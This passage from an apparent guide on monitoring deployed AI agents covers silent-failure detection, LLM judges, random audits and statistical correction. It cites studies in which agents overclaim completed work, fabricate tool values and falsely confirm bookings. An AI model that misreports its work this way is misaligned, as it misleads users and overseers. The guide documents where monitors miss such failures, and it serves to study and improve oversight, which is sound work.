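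The researchers took 100 agent runs chosen by these rules, 100 chosen at random and 100 with at least ten user messages. Three annotators judged whether each run gave a developer enough evidence to form an idea for improving the agent, without knowing how the run had been chosen.

| How the runs were chosen | Informative, all runs | Informative, runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54% | 41% |
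| At least ten user messages | 74% | 50% |
| Combined signs | 82% | 67% |

Choosing conversations by the combined signs was clearly better than choosing at random, but its overall lead over choosing long conversations could be due to chance. The customers were simulated, so real users may show frustration differently.

*TRACER* takes a similar approach, looking across a whole conversation for loops, unexpected replies and illogical use of tools. Such methods are best at finding failures that users noticed but did not report. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules will miss a fluent, unremarkable session with a wrong answer, which describes the headphone session.

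### Compare the agent's claims with its tool results

An agent may tell a customer it has processed a refund when the trace contains no successful call to the payment system. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success. In 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, agents failed 1,730 times and claimed to have completed the task in 36% of those failures.

The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that, in addition to a trigger, an interface that shows customers the actual state of their booking or refund may help them notice silent failures. Telecoms was the only such setting, though, so something else about its tasks may explain the difference.

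Some claims are easy to check from metadata. If a user asks an agent to review 40 files, software can compare those files with the ones the agent opened. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap. The check requires a list of the files the agent should have read, and it can't prove that the agent used a file it opened.

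Other claims need confirmation from the system the agent was supposed to change. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that told a user it had booked two flights without verifying the confirmation page. It then added both flights to the user's calendar, which made the booking look real. A useful rule would flag any booking claim unless the airline's system had returned a confirmation number.

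#### Require a status line

Agents are most likely to invent a value when a tool fails without reporting an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave a model 688 questions it could answer only with a tool, and made the tool return nothing usable. The model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported "ok" but had redacted the value. Most of the dishonest answers asserted a value, and a few gave a false reason for having none.

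The researchers then added one sentence to the system prompt that required the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87% overall. These status lines were accurate at least 99.7% of the time, so a text search for "FAILED" could serve as a trigger. The main experiment used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is no longer a current model, so a team should repeat the test on the model it uses.

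The status line can't show that a tool result is usable but wrong. In the headphone session, the search returned a readable policy, so the agent would have correctly reported success.

### Check later outcomes

Some silent failures become obvious when another system records what happened next. The shop could match each answer about returns with the decision at the returns desk. If the agent told a customer she could return an item and the desk refused it, the software would freeze the trace. A bank could do the same for accounts that its agent approved and that later turned out to be fraudulent, and a software company could do it for generated code that its engineers later reverted.

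To make the match, the shop needs an order number in both records and the agent's answer in a form that software can compare, such as "eligible for return: yes". Keeping a 200-byte record of each session would take the example service 36 GB over six months. With these records, the team could recognise a failure after deleting the conversation, though it might no longer be able to find the cause.

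Outcomes are missing for people who act on a wrong answer and never come back. If the agent wrongly tells a customer that it is too late to return her headphones, she will not go to the returns desk. Similarly, a bank learns whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have. An outcome check can therefore find wrong approvals but miss most wrong refusals.

An outcome can also be bad for unrelated reasons. The desk may have refused the headphones because they were damaged, so a person or another rule has to check the reason for the refusal.

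### Use heartbeats to confirm that work was done

A heartbeat is a message that a job sends each time it completes its work. If the message doesn't arrive on time, an alarm goes off. This catches failures in which nothing happens, such as when an agent stops producing a nightly report that nobody reads often enough to miss.

The heartbeat should come from the end of the job and include a count of the results. A message that only confirms the server is running has the same weakness as a health check. If a bank opens 412 accounts in a day and its agent sends a heartbeat with a count of 409 fraud checks, the difference shows that three checks are missing, even though every step in the traces for those three accounts succeeded.

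Counts do not measure the quality of the work. The agent in Wu's study that invented a crisis at Hugging Face would have sent a normal heartbeat. Planned changes, holidays and quiet days cause false alarms unless the expected count allows for them.

### Look for shifts in outputs

A fault that affects many sessions may change the service's overall output, so a team can track average reply length, the refusal rate, the languages used and how often the agent calls each tool. It can also track embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Panellists in a webinar covered by InfoQ's *AI in Production* (2026) discussed shifts in meaning and embeddings as sources of significant errors.

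Random variation rarely causes false alarms on a large service. If the example service refuses 3% of requests, chance moves the daily share by only about 0.017 percentage points, so a rise to 3.1% would be nearly six standard deviations above normal. But the rise may have a harmless cause, such as a school holiday that changed who was using the service. Comparing replies to similar requests removes some of these false alarms.

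The method can't find a fault that was already present when the team set the baseline. It also misses failures that begin when the world changes but the output stays the same, as with the headphone answer.

### Send test questions to production servers

A team can separate a change in the service from a change in its users by sending the live servers a fixed set of questions throughout the day and comparing the replies with known answers. The shop could ask whether a customer can return headphones after 45 days. This would have caught the mistake if someone had updated the expected answer when the policy changed. Anthropic promised continuous evaluations of this general kind after its faults in 2025.

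The questions have to reach every part of the system, so the team should send them to each server pool directly. With sticky routing like Anthropic's, a test account that reached a healthy server would probably keep reaching healthy ones.

Huo and colleagues point out that the same test can pass once and fail the next time, so a single failure is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose the example service sends 20 questions a day to each of its 125 pools, and a healthy pool answers each one correctly 95% of the time. If the team investigates any pool that gets six or more wrong in a day, it will have a false alarm about every 24 days. A fault that lowered a pool's pass rate to 70% would have a 58% chance of setting off the alarm on the first day and an 83% chance within two days. The 2,500 daily questions would add only 0.25% to the traffic.

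For agents, the team also has to check side effects, such as whether the agent changed the right database entry. That requires test accounts where the agent can act safely. The questions also cover only the situations someone thought of. For example, a set of questions without attachments will never reveal a fault that affects only sessions with an attached file.

### Have an LLM judge read the sessions

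An LLM judge can assess sessions that fit no simple rule. The example service's sessions contain about 20 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of 50 cents per million tokens, having a judge read them all would cost about $10,000 a day. The team would still need permission to do this.

#### Why most flags are wrong

Let *π* be the share of sessions that fail silently, *r* the judge's recall and *f* the share of other sessions that it wrongly flags. Then

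share of flags that are right = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

On the example service, *π* is 0.5%. A judge with 80% recall that wrongly flags 2% of other sessions catches 4,000 silent failures a day and raises 19,900 false alarms. It flags 2.4% of traffic, and one in six of those flags is correct. Checking every flag for a minute would take about 50 people working full-time.

| Recall | Other sessions wrongly flagged | Flags a day | Silent failures caught | Flags that are right |
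|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 23,900 | 4,000 | 1 in 6 |
| 100% | 2% | 24,900 | 5,000 | 1 in 5 |
| 80% | 0.4% | 7,980 | 4,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 44% | 20% | 201,200 | 2,200 | 1 in 91 |

Perfect recall barely improves the odds, because false alarms still outnumber real failures. Reducing false alarms helps much more. The calculation treats the 15,000 visible failures like good sessions. A real judge would flag many of them too, adding work but also finding real faults.

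The last row uses measured rates. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026), the best monitor based on agents' observable behaviour detected about 44% of failures when allowed to stop 20% of good runs by mistake. Its task was harder because it had to decide while the agent was still working. Even so, 80% and 2% are optimistic, and a team should not assume it will achieve them without testing.

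A trigger that takes less compute than the judge can choose which sessions the judge reads, so that a larger share of its flags are correct. Suppose a tool check selects 100,000 sessions that include half of the silent failures. With the original error rates, the judge would flag 3,950 of these sessions, and about half of those flags would be correct. But recall would fall from 80% to 40%. The judge's false-alarm rate may also be higher for these sessions, because the tool check has already selected ones that look odd.

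#### Confident language misleads judges

Advani tested five models as judges of false success, with several prompts each. Even with the full task specification, no judge had more than a 0.65 chance of finding a random false success more suspicious than a random true success. Guessing would give 0.5. The judges gave much higher completion scores to runs that contained confident claims of success, whether or not the agent had done the work.

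A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. For the same number of flags, such detectors found four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. The detectors also need labelled examples from the same kind of work, which a new service will not have, though later outcomes could supply some of them.

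Results were more encouraging in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, where the judge generally detected when an agent claimed success without doing the work. In one case, it flagged an email that mentioned an attached handbook when the agent had attached nothing. The judge was checking a specific requirement, which may be easier than deciding whether a whole task succeeded.

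A judge also tends to find the problems its developers have already described to it. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, therefore advise including some random traces in every batch that people review.

#### Whether judges can replace complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether users supply information that models lack. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and planted errors in them, such as a reversed condition or a missing safety detail. A model then tried to correct each answer, once with simulated user feedback and once without.

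| What the feedback told the model | Larger model corrected | Smaller model corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That there was a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

With full feedback, the models resolved 9 to 32 percentage points more cases. Yet when an LLM judge compared the larger model's two versions, it chose the one made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with feedback 27% of the time. The rest were ties. Even in cases where the error was fixed only with feedback, the judge chose the larger model's corrected version only 55% of the time, compared with 81% for the smaller model.

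The larger model was worse at judging errors that it could not fix without feedback. It picked the correct version 72% of the time for these errors, compared with 88% for those it could fix alone. A judge similar to the agent will therefore tend to miss the mistakes that the agent cannot fix without feedback. On the example service, a judge with 80% recall misses 1,000 silent failures a day, and these may be the same few kinds of mistake every day.

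The experiment compared revised answers, whereas a monitoring judge has to decide whether to flag a single session. The pattern was similar in real conversations, where judges chose the corrected version in 34% to 54% of cases. That result is less reliable because the automatic measure of what counted as corrected agreed only weakly with human reviewers (kappa 0.24, against 0.81 for the planted errors).

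Even so, these results are a good reason not to replace complaints with judges. A user may know what they meant to ask, or may have run the code and seen it fail, and a judge can't recover that from the trace. Both models did better even when told only that something was wrong, so a thumbs-down is worth collecting, though a comment box where users can explain the problem is more useful. Silent failures usually come with no user feedback, so a judge needs other evidence, such as tool records and later outcomes.

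### Summarise many conversations at once

A judge looks at sessions one by one. Other systems summarise large numbers of conversations so that a team can spot common patterns without reading any of them. Anthropic described such a system in 2024 under the name Clio and now calls it Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains how it works:

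1. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers the same questions about each, such as what task the user is working on.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters.
3. Claude writes a name and a short description for each cluster.
4. The system removes clusters with too few conversations or accounts.
5. Researchers receive the descriptions and counts but never the conversations.

In a 2026 pilot, three outside research groups each studied about 250,000 conversations this way. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the results but could not.

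Such a system can find failures that nobody defined in advance, if they are common and the system's questions reveal them. Sorting conversations by topic would show the shop only that many customers ask about returns. If the questions also covered the returns period the agent had stated, the summary would repeatedly show "60 days", and any employee who knew the policy would see the mistake.

The system misses failures that affect too few sessions to form a cluster. Suppose a fault affects 100 sessions a day on the example service and the system reads a quarter of all sessions. The sample will include about 25 of the affected sessions, and if the minimum cluster size is 50, the system will remove them or merge them into another cluster. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially to improve privacy, which will hide more small problems. The pilot also excluded business and API customers.

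The summaries are a poor measure of how often something goes wrong. Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question calls for criticism of each one, so the question needs an option such as "nothing notable". The system's instructions also favour clear descriptions of harm, so it can label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to estimate how common a behaviour is, and the open-ended clusters to understand what it looks like.

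An engineer who sees a worrying cluster can't open the traces behind it, so the team needs another way to find examples. *Insights Generator* (2026) instead gives engineers trace identifiers and exact quotations for each finding. It uses LLM agents to test ideas about failures across a whole collection of traces. The agents first calculate statistics for all the traces, then compare 50 to 100 of them closely and repeat the comparison with different samples. An engineer can check each finding against the traces, but the method suits only a team that has permission to read them.

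## Audit random samples to measure what is missed

Complaints and detectors pick out sessions that look unusual, so a team can't use those sessions alone to estimate how many failures it has missed. It also needs to audit a random sample, setting each session's chance of selection before the draw. For example, it can turn each session's identifier into a random-looking number and review the sessions whose numbers fall below a threshold.

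If the example service reviews 1,000 random sessions a day, they will contain about five silent failures. The 943 complaint traces contain 2.5 on average, by chance. Each random session represents 1,000 sessions, so five failures imply about 5,000 across the service. Complaint traces can't be scaled up this way because the number of sessions each one represents is unknown.

Silent failures make up 0.5% of the complaints without a visible failure, which is close to the true rate only because silent failures and good sessions have the same complaint rate in this example. If users complained twice as often after silent failures, the share would roughly double, and the team would need a random sample to find out why.

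Social media companies already run audits like this. Meta has people review samples of views on Facebook and Instagram to estimate what share show content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system's estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so the audit provides information that the reports do not.

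### How precise a random audit is

Suppose reviewers recognise every silent failure they read and find exactly the expected number.

| Period | Sessions reviewed | Silent failures found | 95% interval for silent failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 1,000 | 5 | 1,600 to 11,600 |
| One week | 7,000 | 35 | 3,500 to 7,000 |
| Thirty days | 30,000 | 150 | 4,200 to 5,900 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many reviews. The size of the service hardly matters, because 1,000 random sessions measure a percentage equally well whether they come from one million sessions or ten million.

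A weekly audit of this size is too small to detect modest changes. Silent failures would have to change by about two-thirds from one week to the next for the team to have an 80% chance of noticing, according to the planning formula that Dobi and colleagues use. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy area and can detect weekly changes of 5% to 6.5%.

#### When reviewers find nothing

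If a share *π* of sessions fail, the chance of finding no failures in *n* random sessions is (1 − *π*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*nπ*). That chance drops to 5% when *nπ* is about 3. This gives the rule of three:

95% upper limit after no failures in *n* sessions ≈ 3/*n*.

A team that finds no failures in 1,000 sessions can therefore rule out a failure rate above 0.3%, but 0.3% would still be 3,000 failures a day on the example service. Meta also publishes only an upper limit for violations too rare to measure precisely.

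The same calculation gives the number of sessions a team must read to encounter a rare failure. If a fault affects one session in 10,000, or 100 a day on the example service, the team must sample about 30,000 sessions at random to have a 95% chance of including an affected one. At 1,000 reviews a day, that takes a month. Random audits are therefore a poor way to find rare but serious faults, so the team still needs triggers for those.

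### Review suspicious sessions more often

A team can review suspicious sessions at a higher rate and still get an unbiased estimate if it weights the results. Suppose a detector flags 20,000 sessions that contain 2,000 of the silent failures, and the team has time to review 500 sessions.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Silent failures (unknown to the team) | 2,000 | 3,000 |
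| Sessions reviewed at random | 200 | 300 |
| Sessions that each review stands for | 100 | 3,267 |
| Silent failures found, on average | 20 | 0.9 |
| Estimated silent failures | 2,000 | 3,000 |

Each failure counts as one divided by its session's chance of selection:

estimated failures = sum of 1/(chance of selection) over the failures found.

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Without the weights, about 21 failures in 500 reviews would give an estimated failure rate of 4.2%, more than eight times the true rate.

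#### How unstable the weighted estimate is

Reviewers will find a whole number of failures, not 0.9. The table shows what the team would report after finding the usual 20 failures among the flagged sessions.

| Failures found in the 300 unflagged sessions | Chance | Estimated silent failures a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 37% | 5,300 |
| 2 | 17% | 8,500 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 11,800 or more |

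The estimate is right on average, but on two days in five the team would report 2,000 and miss most of the failures. Its standard error is about 3,150, the same as for 500 sessions chosen at random from the whole service. However, the team would have about 21 failures to study instead of 2.5.

Neyman allocation gives a more precise total by dividing the reviews in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its results, which is √(*π*(1 − *π*)) for a failure rate *π*. Here it assigns about 50 reviews to flagged sessions and 450 to unflagged ones, which lowers the standard error to about 2,700. The gain is small because the detector misses 60% of the silent failures, so most of the uncertainty is in the unflagged group. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) also found modest gains on its test data. An approximate version had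 about 84% of the mean squared error of simple random sampling, compared with about 91% for dividing the reviews equally or by group size alone.

A team doesn't know the failure rates in advance, so *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) starts with a pilot of ten reviews per group and uses the results to allocate the rest. It adds half a success and half a failure to each pilot, because otherwise a group with no failures in its pilot would appear to have no variation and get hardly any further reviews. On the example service, a typical pilot would find one failure in the flagged group and none in the unflagged group. The method would then give about 474 of the 500 reviews to unflagged sessions, which is close to the ideal split.

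Pinterest's system uses a risk score instead of two groups. An item's chance of selection rises with its score and its number of views, and a small minimum chance keeps unscored items eligible. This raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that moderate use of the score narrowed the interval by 46%. Relying too heavily on the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as moderate use did, because a few unlikely selections then carried very large weights.

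### Correct for an imperfect judge

The share of sessions an LLM judge flags can differ greatly from the true failure rate. The judge described earlier, which catches 80% of silent failures and wrongly flags 2% of other sessions, flags 2.39% of traffic, nearly five times the true rate of silent failures.

#### Rogan–Gladen

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Let *p* be the share of sessions the judge flags, *r* its recall and *f* the share of other sessions it wrongly flags. Then *p* = *πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*, and solving for the failure rate gives

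*π* = (*p* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

With the figures above, (2.39% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 0.5%, which is correct. But the team has to estimate *f* from human reviews, and a small error in that estimate can change the result a lot.

| False-flag rate the team assumes | Estimated silent failures a day |
|---|---|
| 1.8% | 7,500 |
| 2.0% (correct) | 5,000 |
| 2.2% | 2,400 |
| 2.4% | Less than zero |

People would have to review about 75,000 sessions to measure *f* to within 0.1 percentage points, and the corrected estimate would still have a margin of error of about 1,300. If those sessions were a random sample, counting the silent failures in them would give an estimate with a margin of about 500. For rare failures, the correction can therefore be less precise than an estimate made directly from the same human reviews.

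The correction works better when failures are common. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate intervals that include the uncertainty in *r* and *f*. In one of their examples, about 200 human-labelled answers are enough for an interval ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide might be useful for comparing two chatbots' accuracy, but not for measuring a failure rate of 0.5%. The correction also becomes unstable if the judge flags good and bad sessions at similar rates, because *r* − *f* is then close to zero.

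Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and a labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the flagged items are false alarms. Pinterest therefore tunes its LLM labeller mainly to avoid false flags, and plans to correct the measured violation rate for labeller errors once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of it. It estimates those errors from a random part of the same sample, since a separate test set might contain easier or harder cases.

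#### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the human reviews and uses the judge only to adjust for an unusual sample. In the version given by *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026),

estimate = failure rate people found in the sample + *λ* × (judge's flag rate for all sessions − judge's flag rate in the sample).

Suppose people find five silent failures in 1,000 random sessions, a rate of 0.5%. The judge flags 2.8% of those sessions but only 2.39% of all sessions, so the sample probably contains slightly too many failures. The factor *λ* sets how much of that 0.41-point difference to subtract, and its best value here is about 0.17. The estimate becomes 0.5% − 0.17 × 0.41%, or about 0.43%.

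With this judge, 1,000 human reviews give about the same precision as 1,150 would without it. If the judge wrongly flagged only 0.4% of sessions, they would give the precision of about 1,660. Even a bad judge would not bias the result, because its flag rate in a random sample is on average the same as its rate across all sessions, so the two cancel out. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses a similar adjustment and does not require its judges to be unbiased or independent of one another. For a service like this one, prediction-powered inference is the better choice.

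For agents, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly recommends random human audits as the default when there is money for them, with a panel of judges as a secondary check.

#### A judge that reports nothing

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the automatic checks on a deployed food-ordering agent. In 100 simulated conversations, the final pass-or-fail check flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. No formula can recover the true defect rate from zero flags, because when the flagged share *p* is 0, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is zero or negative.

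The judge had detected many of the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. However, the final check was based only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, not on the judge's notes and scores. The simulated conversations over-represented the defects that the check was worst at catching, so it might have done better on ordinary traffic. Even so, a team should confirm that a judge's findings lead to a review.

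### When reviewers cannot see the error either

Human reviewers also miss failures. When two reviewers independently read 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one flagged 15 and the other flagged nine, including eight that both flagged. Of the eight conversations that only one reviewer flagged, seven had real defects that the other had missed.

If the example service's reviewers recognise only 60% of silent failures, they will find about three in 1,000 sessions and estimate 3,000 a day. Reviewing more sessions would narrow the interval around that estimate but would not correct the undercount.

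Meta sometimes has two people review a sample and a third settle any disagreement. Suppose three reviewers each have 60% recall and make independent mistakes. The team will catch 65% of the failures if the third person reads the session without knowing why a colleague flagged it. That rises to 84% if the third person sees the reason and can then recognise every real failure. But if none of the reviewers knows that the returns policy has changed, they will all approve the headphone answer.

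Better evidence helps more than extra votes in such cases. Reviewers need the current policy, the tool results and, for technical subjects, a specialist's help. The team can also check a month later what happened after the same random sessions, for example whether the shop accepted the headphones, which is much more practical for 1,000 sessions than for a million.

Reviewers should be able to answer "cannot tell". If they find five failures in 1,000 sessions and can't decide about another 50, the failure rate in the sample is between 0.5% and 5.5%. The team could send ten of the undecided sessions, chosen at random, to a specialist and count each result five times. That would reduce the uncertainty more than reading another 1,000 sessions in the same way.

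### Why capture–recapture leaves out silent failures

Capture–recapture may look like a cheaper way to estimate what complaints miss. Ecologists developed it to count animals, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how many cases their records lack. *Salmonella* researchers used it in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*. For two lists, the formula in *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* is

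total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / (cases on both lists).

Suppose the example service has 450 confirmed failures from complaints and 3,000 from an automatic detector for visible failures, such as code that does not run. Ninety failures are on both lists, so the detector found 20% of the failures users reported. If it also found 20% of the rest, the total is 3,000 / 0.2, or 15,000.

That is the correct number of visible failures, but it omits all 5,000 silent ones. They never appear on either list, so the overlap can't be used to estimate how many there are.

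Using a detector that catches some silent failures does not solve the problem. If practically no complaints concern silent failures, the expected estimate is

15,000 + 5,000 × (detector's recall for silent failures / its recall for visible failures).

If the detector is half as good at finding silent failures as visible ones, the estimate becomes 17,500. The team cannot calculate that ratio from the two lists, because every failure that appears on both is visible.

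The estimate for visible failures can be wrong too. The two-list method assumes that the lists are independent and that every case is equally likely to appear, according to *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*. If users and the detector both notice the most obvious failures, more cases will appear on both lists. An overlap of 180 instead of 90 would halve the estimate to 7,500. In *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, the researchers expected mild cases of whooping cough to be harder to find in every source, so they chose a method that gives a lower bound.

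*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists so that researchers can check whether the lists depend on each other. For silent failures, making one of the lists a random audit matters more. In a typical week, the example service's audit would find 35 silent failures, of which the detector from the stratified audit would have flagged about 14. That gives the detector a recall of about 40%, with a 95% interval from 24% to 58%.

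### Plant failures to test recall

A team can also create failures deliberately and count how many its monitoring catches. The shop could put last year's returns policy in a copy of its search index and have test accounts ask about headphones. If the team plants 100 such failures and catches 80, the monitoring's recall for that kind of failure is about 80%, with a 95% interval from 71% to 87%. To get 100 examples from a random audit, the team would have to read about 20,000 sessions.

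The team should test each stage separately. If a detector flags 80 of 100 planted failures and reviewers recognise only 48 of those 80, overall recall is 48%, and most of the misses happen at review. Reviewers should not know which sessions are planted, because people who expect a test read more carefully.

Auditors can also use planted failures to correct the audit's results. If reviewers recognise 60% of the planted failures and find three real ones in 1,000 sessions, the corrected rate is 3 / 0.6, or five per 1,000. The planted sessions must not count towards the failure rate, and no real customer should receive a deliberately wrong answer.

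A test with planted failures measures recall only for the kinds of failure that someone thought to plant. Planted failures are often cruder than real ones, and a team that has already used the same examples to improve its detector will get an inflated score. The measured recall is therefore probably too high for real failures. Failures revealed by outsiders or late complaints make good test cases if the team has not already used them to adjust the detector.

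### Divide 1,000 reviews a day

How a team should divide its reviews depends on whether it mainly wants to fix faults or to know how often the service fails. The table uses the same detector as before, and the random sessions come from those the detector did not flag.

| | To fix faults fast | To know the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with complaints | 400 | 50 |
| Flagged sessions | 500 | 100 |
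| Random unflagged sessions | 100 | 850 |
| Visible failures found through complaints | 191 | 24 |
| Silent failures found | 51 | 13 |
| Standard error of a week's estimate of daily silent failures | About 2,000 | About 700 |

With the first allocation, reviewers find four times as many silent failures as with the second, but the team has only a very rough estimate of how many there are, because a week's random reviews would include only about two. The second allocation gives the team a useful estimate each week but leaves most complaints unread.

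The number of failures found exaggerates the benefit of reading complaints. If 100 of the 191 visible failures come from one fault, an engineer may need to read only a few of them. The team should group similar complaints first and use the time saved to review flagged or random sessions.

For most services, a reasonable starting point is to review 300 complaints, 400 flagged sessions and 300 random sessions a day. Reviewers would find about 42 silent failures a day, and a month of random reviews would give a standard error of about 570. If the team needs a faster answer after a major release, it can switch to the second allocation for a week. It should not cut the random reviews to zero when complaints surge, because it would lose its measure of silent failures while the service may be changing.

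### What an assessor should ask

In the NIST workshops, one attendee said that uncertainty in monitoring was "underappreciated, in fact, ignored", as Rao and colleagues report. Others raised the streetlight effect, which is the tendency to search where data is easiest to get. An assessor can check for both problems, and for several others, by asking these questions:

1. Which sessions could never enter the audit? Customers with zero data retention are a likely gap. Meta states that its measurements cover more than 90% of views but exclude private messages, and an AI developer should be able to give a similar figure.
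2. What was each session's chance of selection, and did the team fix it before the draw? If reviewers chose sessions that looked interesting, nobody can weight the results.
3. How many failures did reviewers find, and what is the interval? "0.5%" could mean five failures in 1,000 sessions or 500 in 100,000.
4. If the team found no failures, how many sessions did it read? The assessor can divide three by that number to see what rate is still possible.
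5. What could reviewers compare the answers with, and how often did they answer "cannot tell"?
6. What share of the silent failures in the random audit had the detectors already flagged? The assessor should also ask for the results on planted failures and find out who designed them.
7. When did people last measure the judge's errors on live sessions? Updating the judge or the agent can make the old figures wrong.
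8. How long does the team keep traces, and what share of complaints arrive after it has deleted them?
9. How would someone outside the conversation report harm, and could the team find the session responsible?
10. Does anyone benefit from a low failure count? Workshop attendees mentioned Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. A manager whose bonus depends on the count should not choose the sample or settle disputed cases.
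11. "If anything is found, who can act on it?" An attendee asked this at one of the workshops. A good answer names a person who can stop a release or switch off a tool, and gives an example of when they did.
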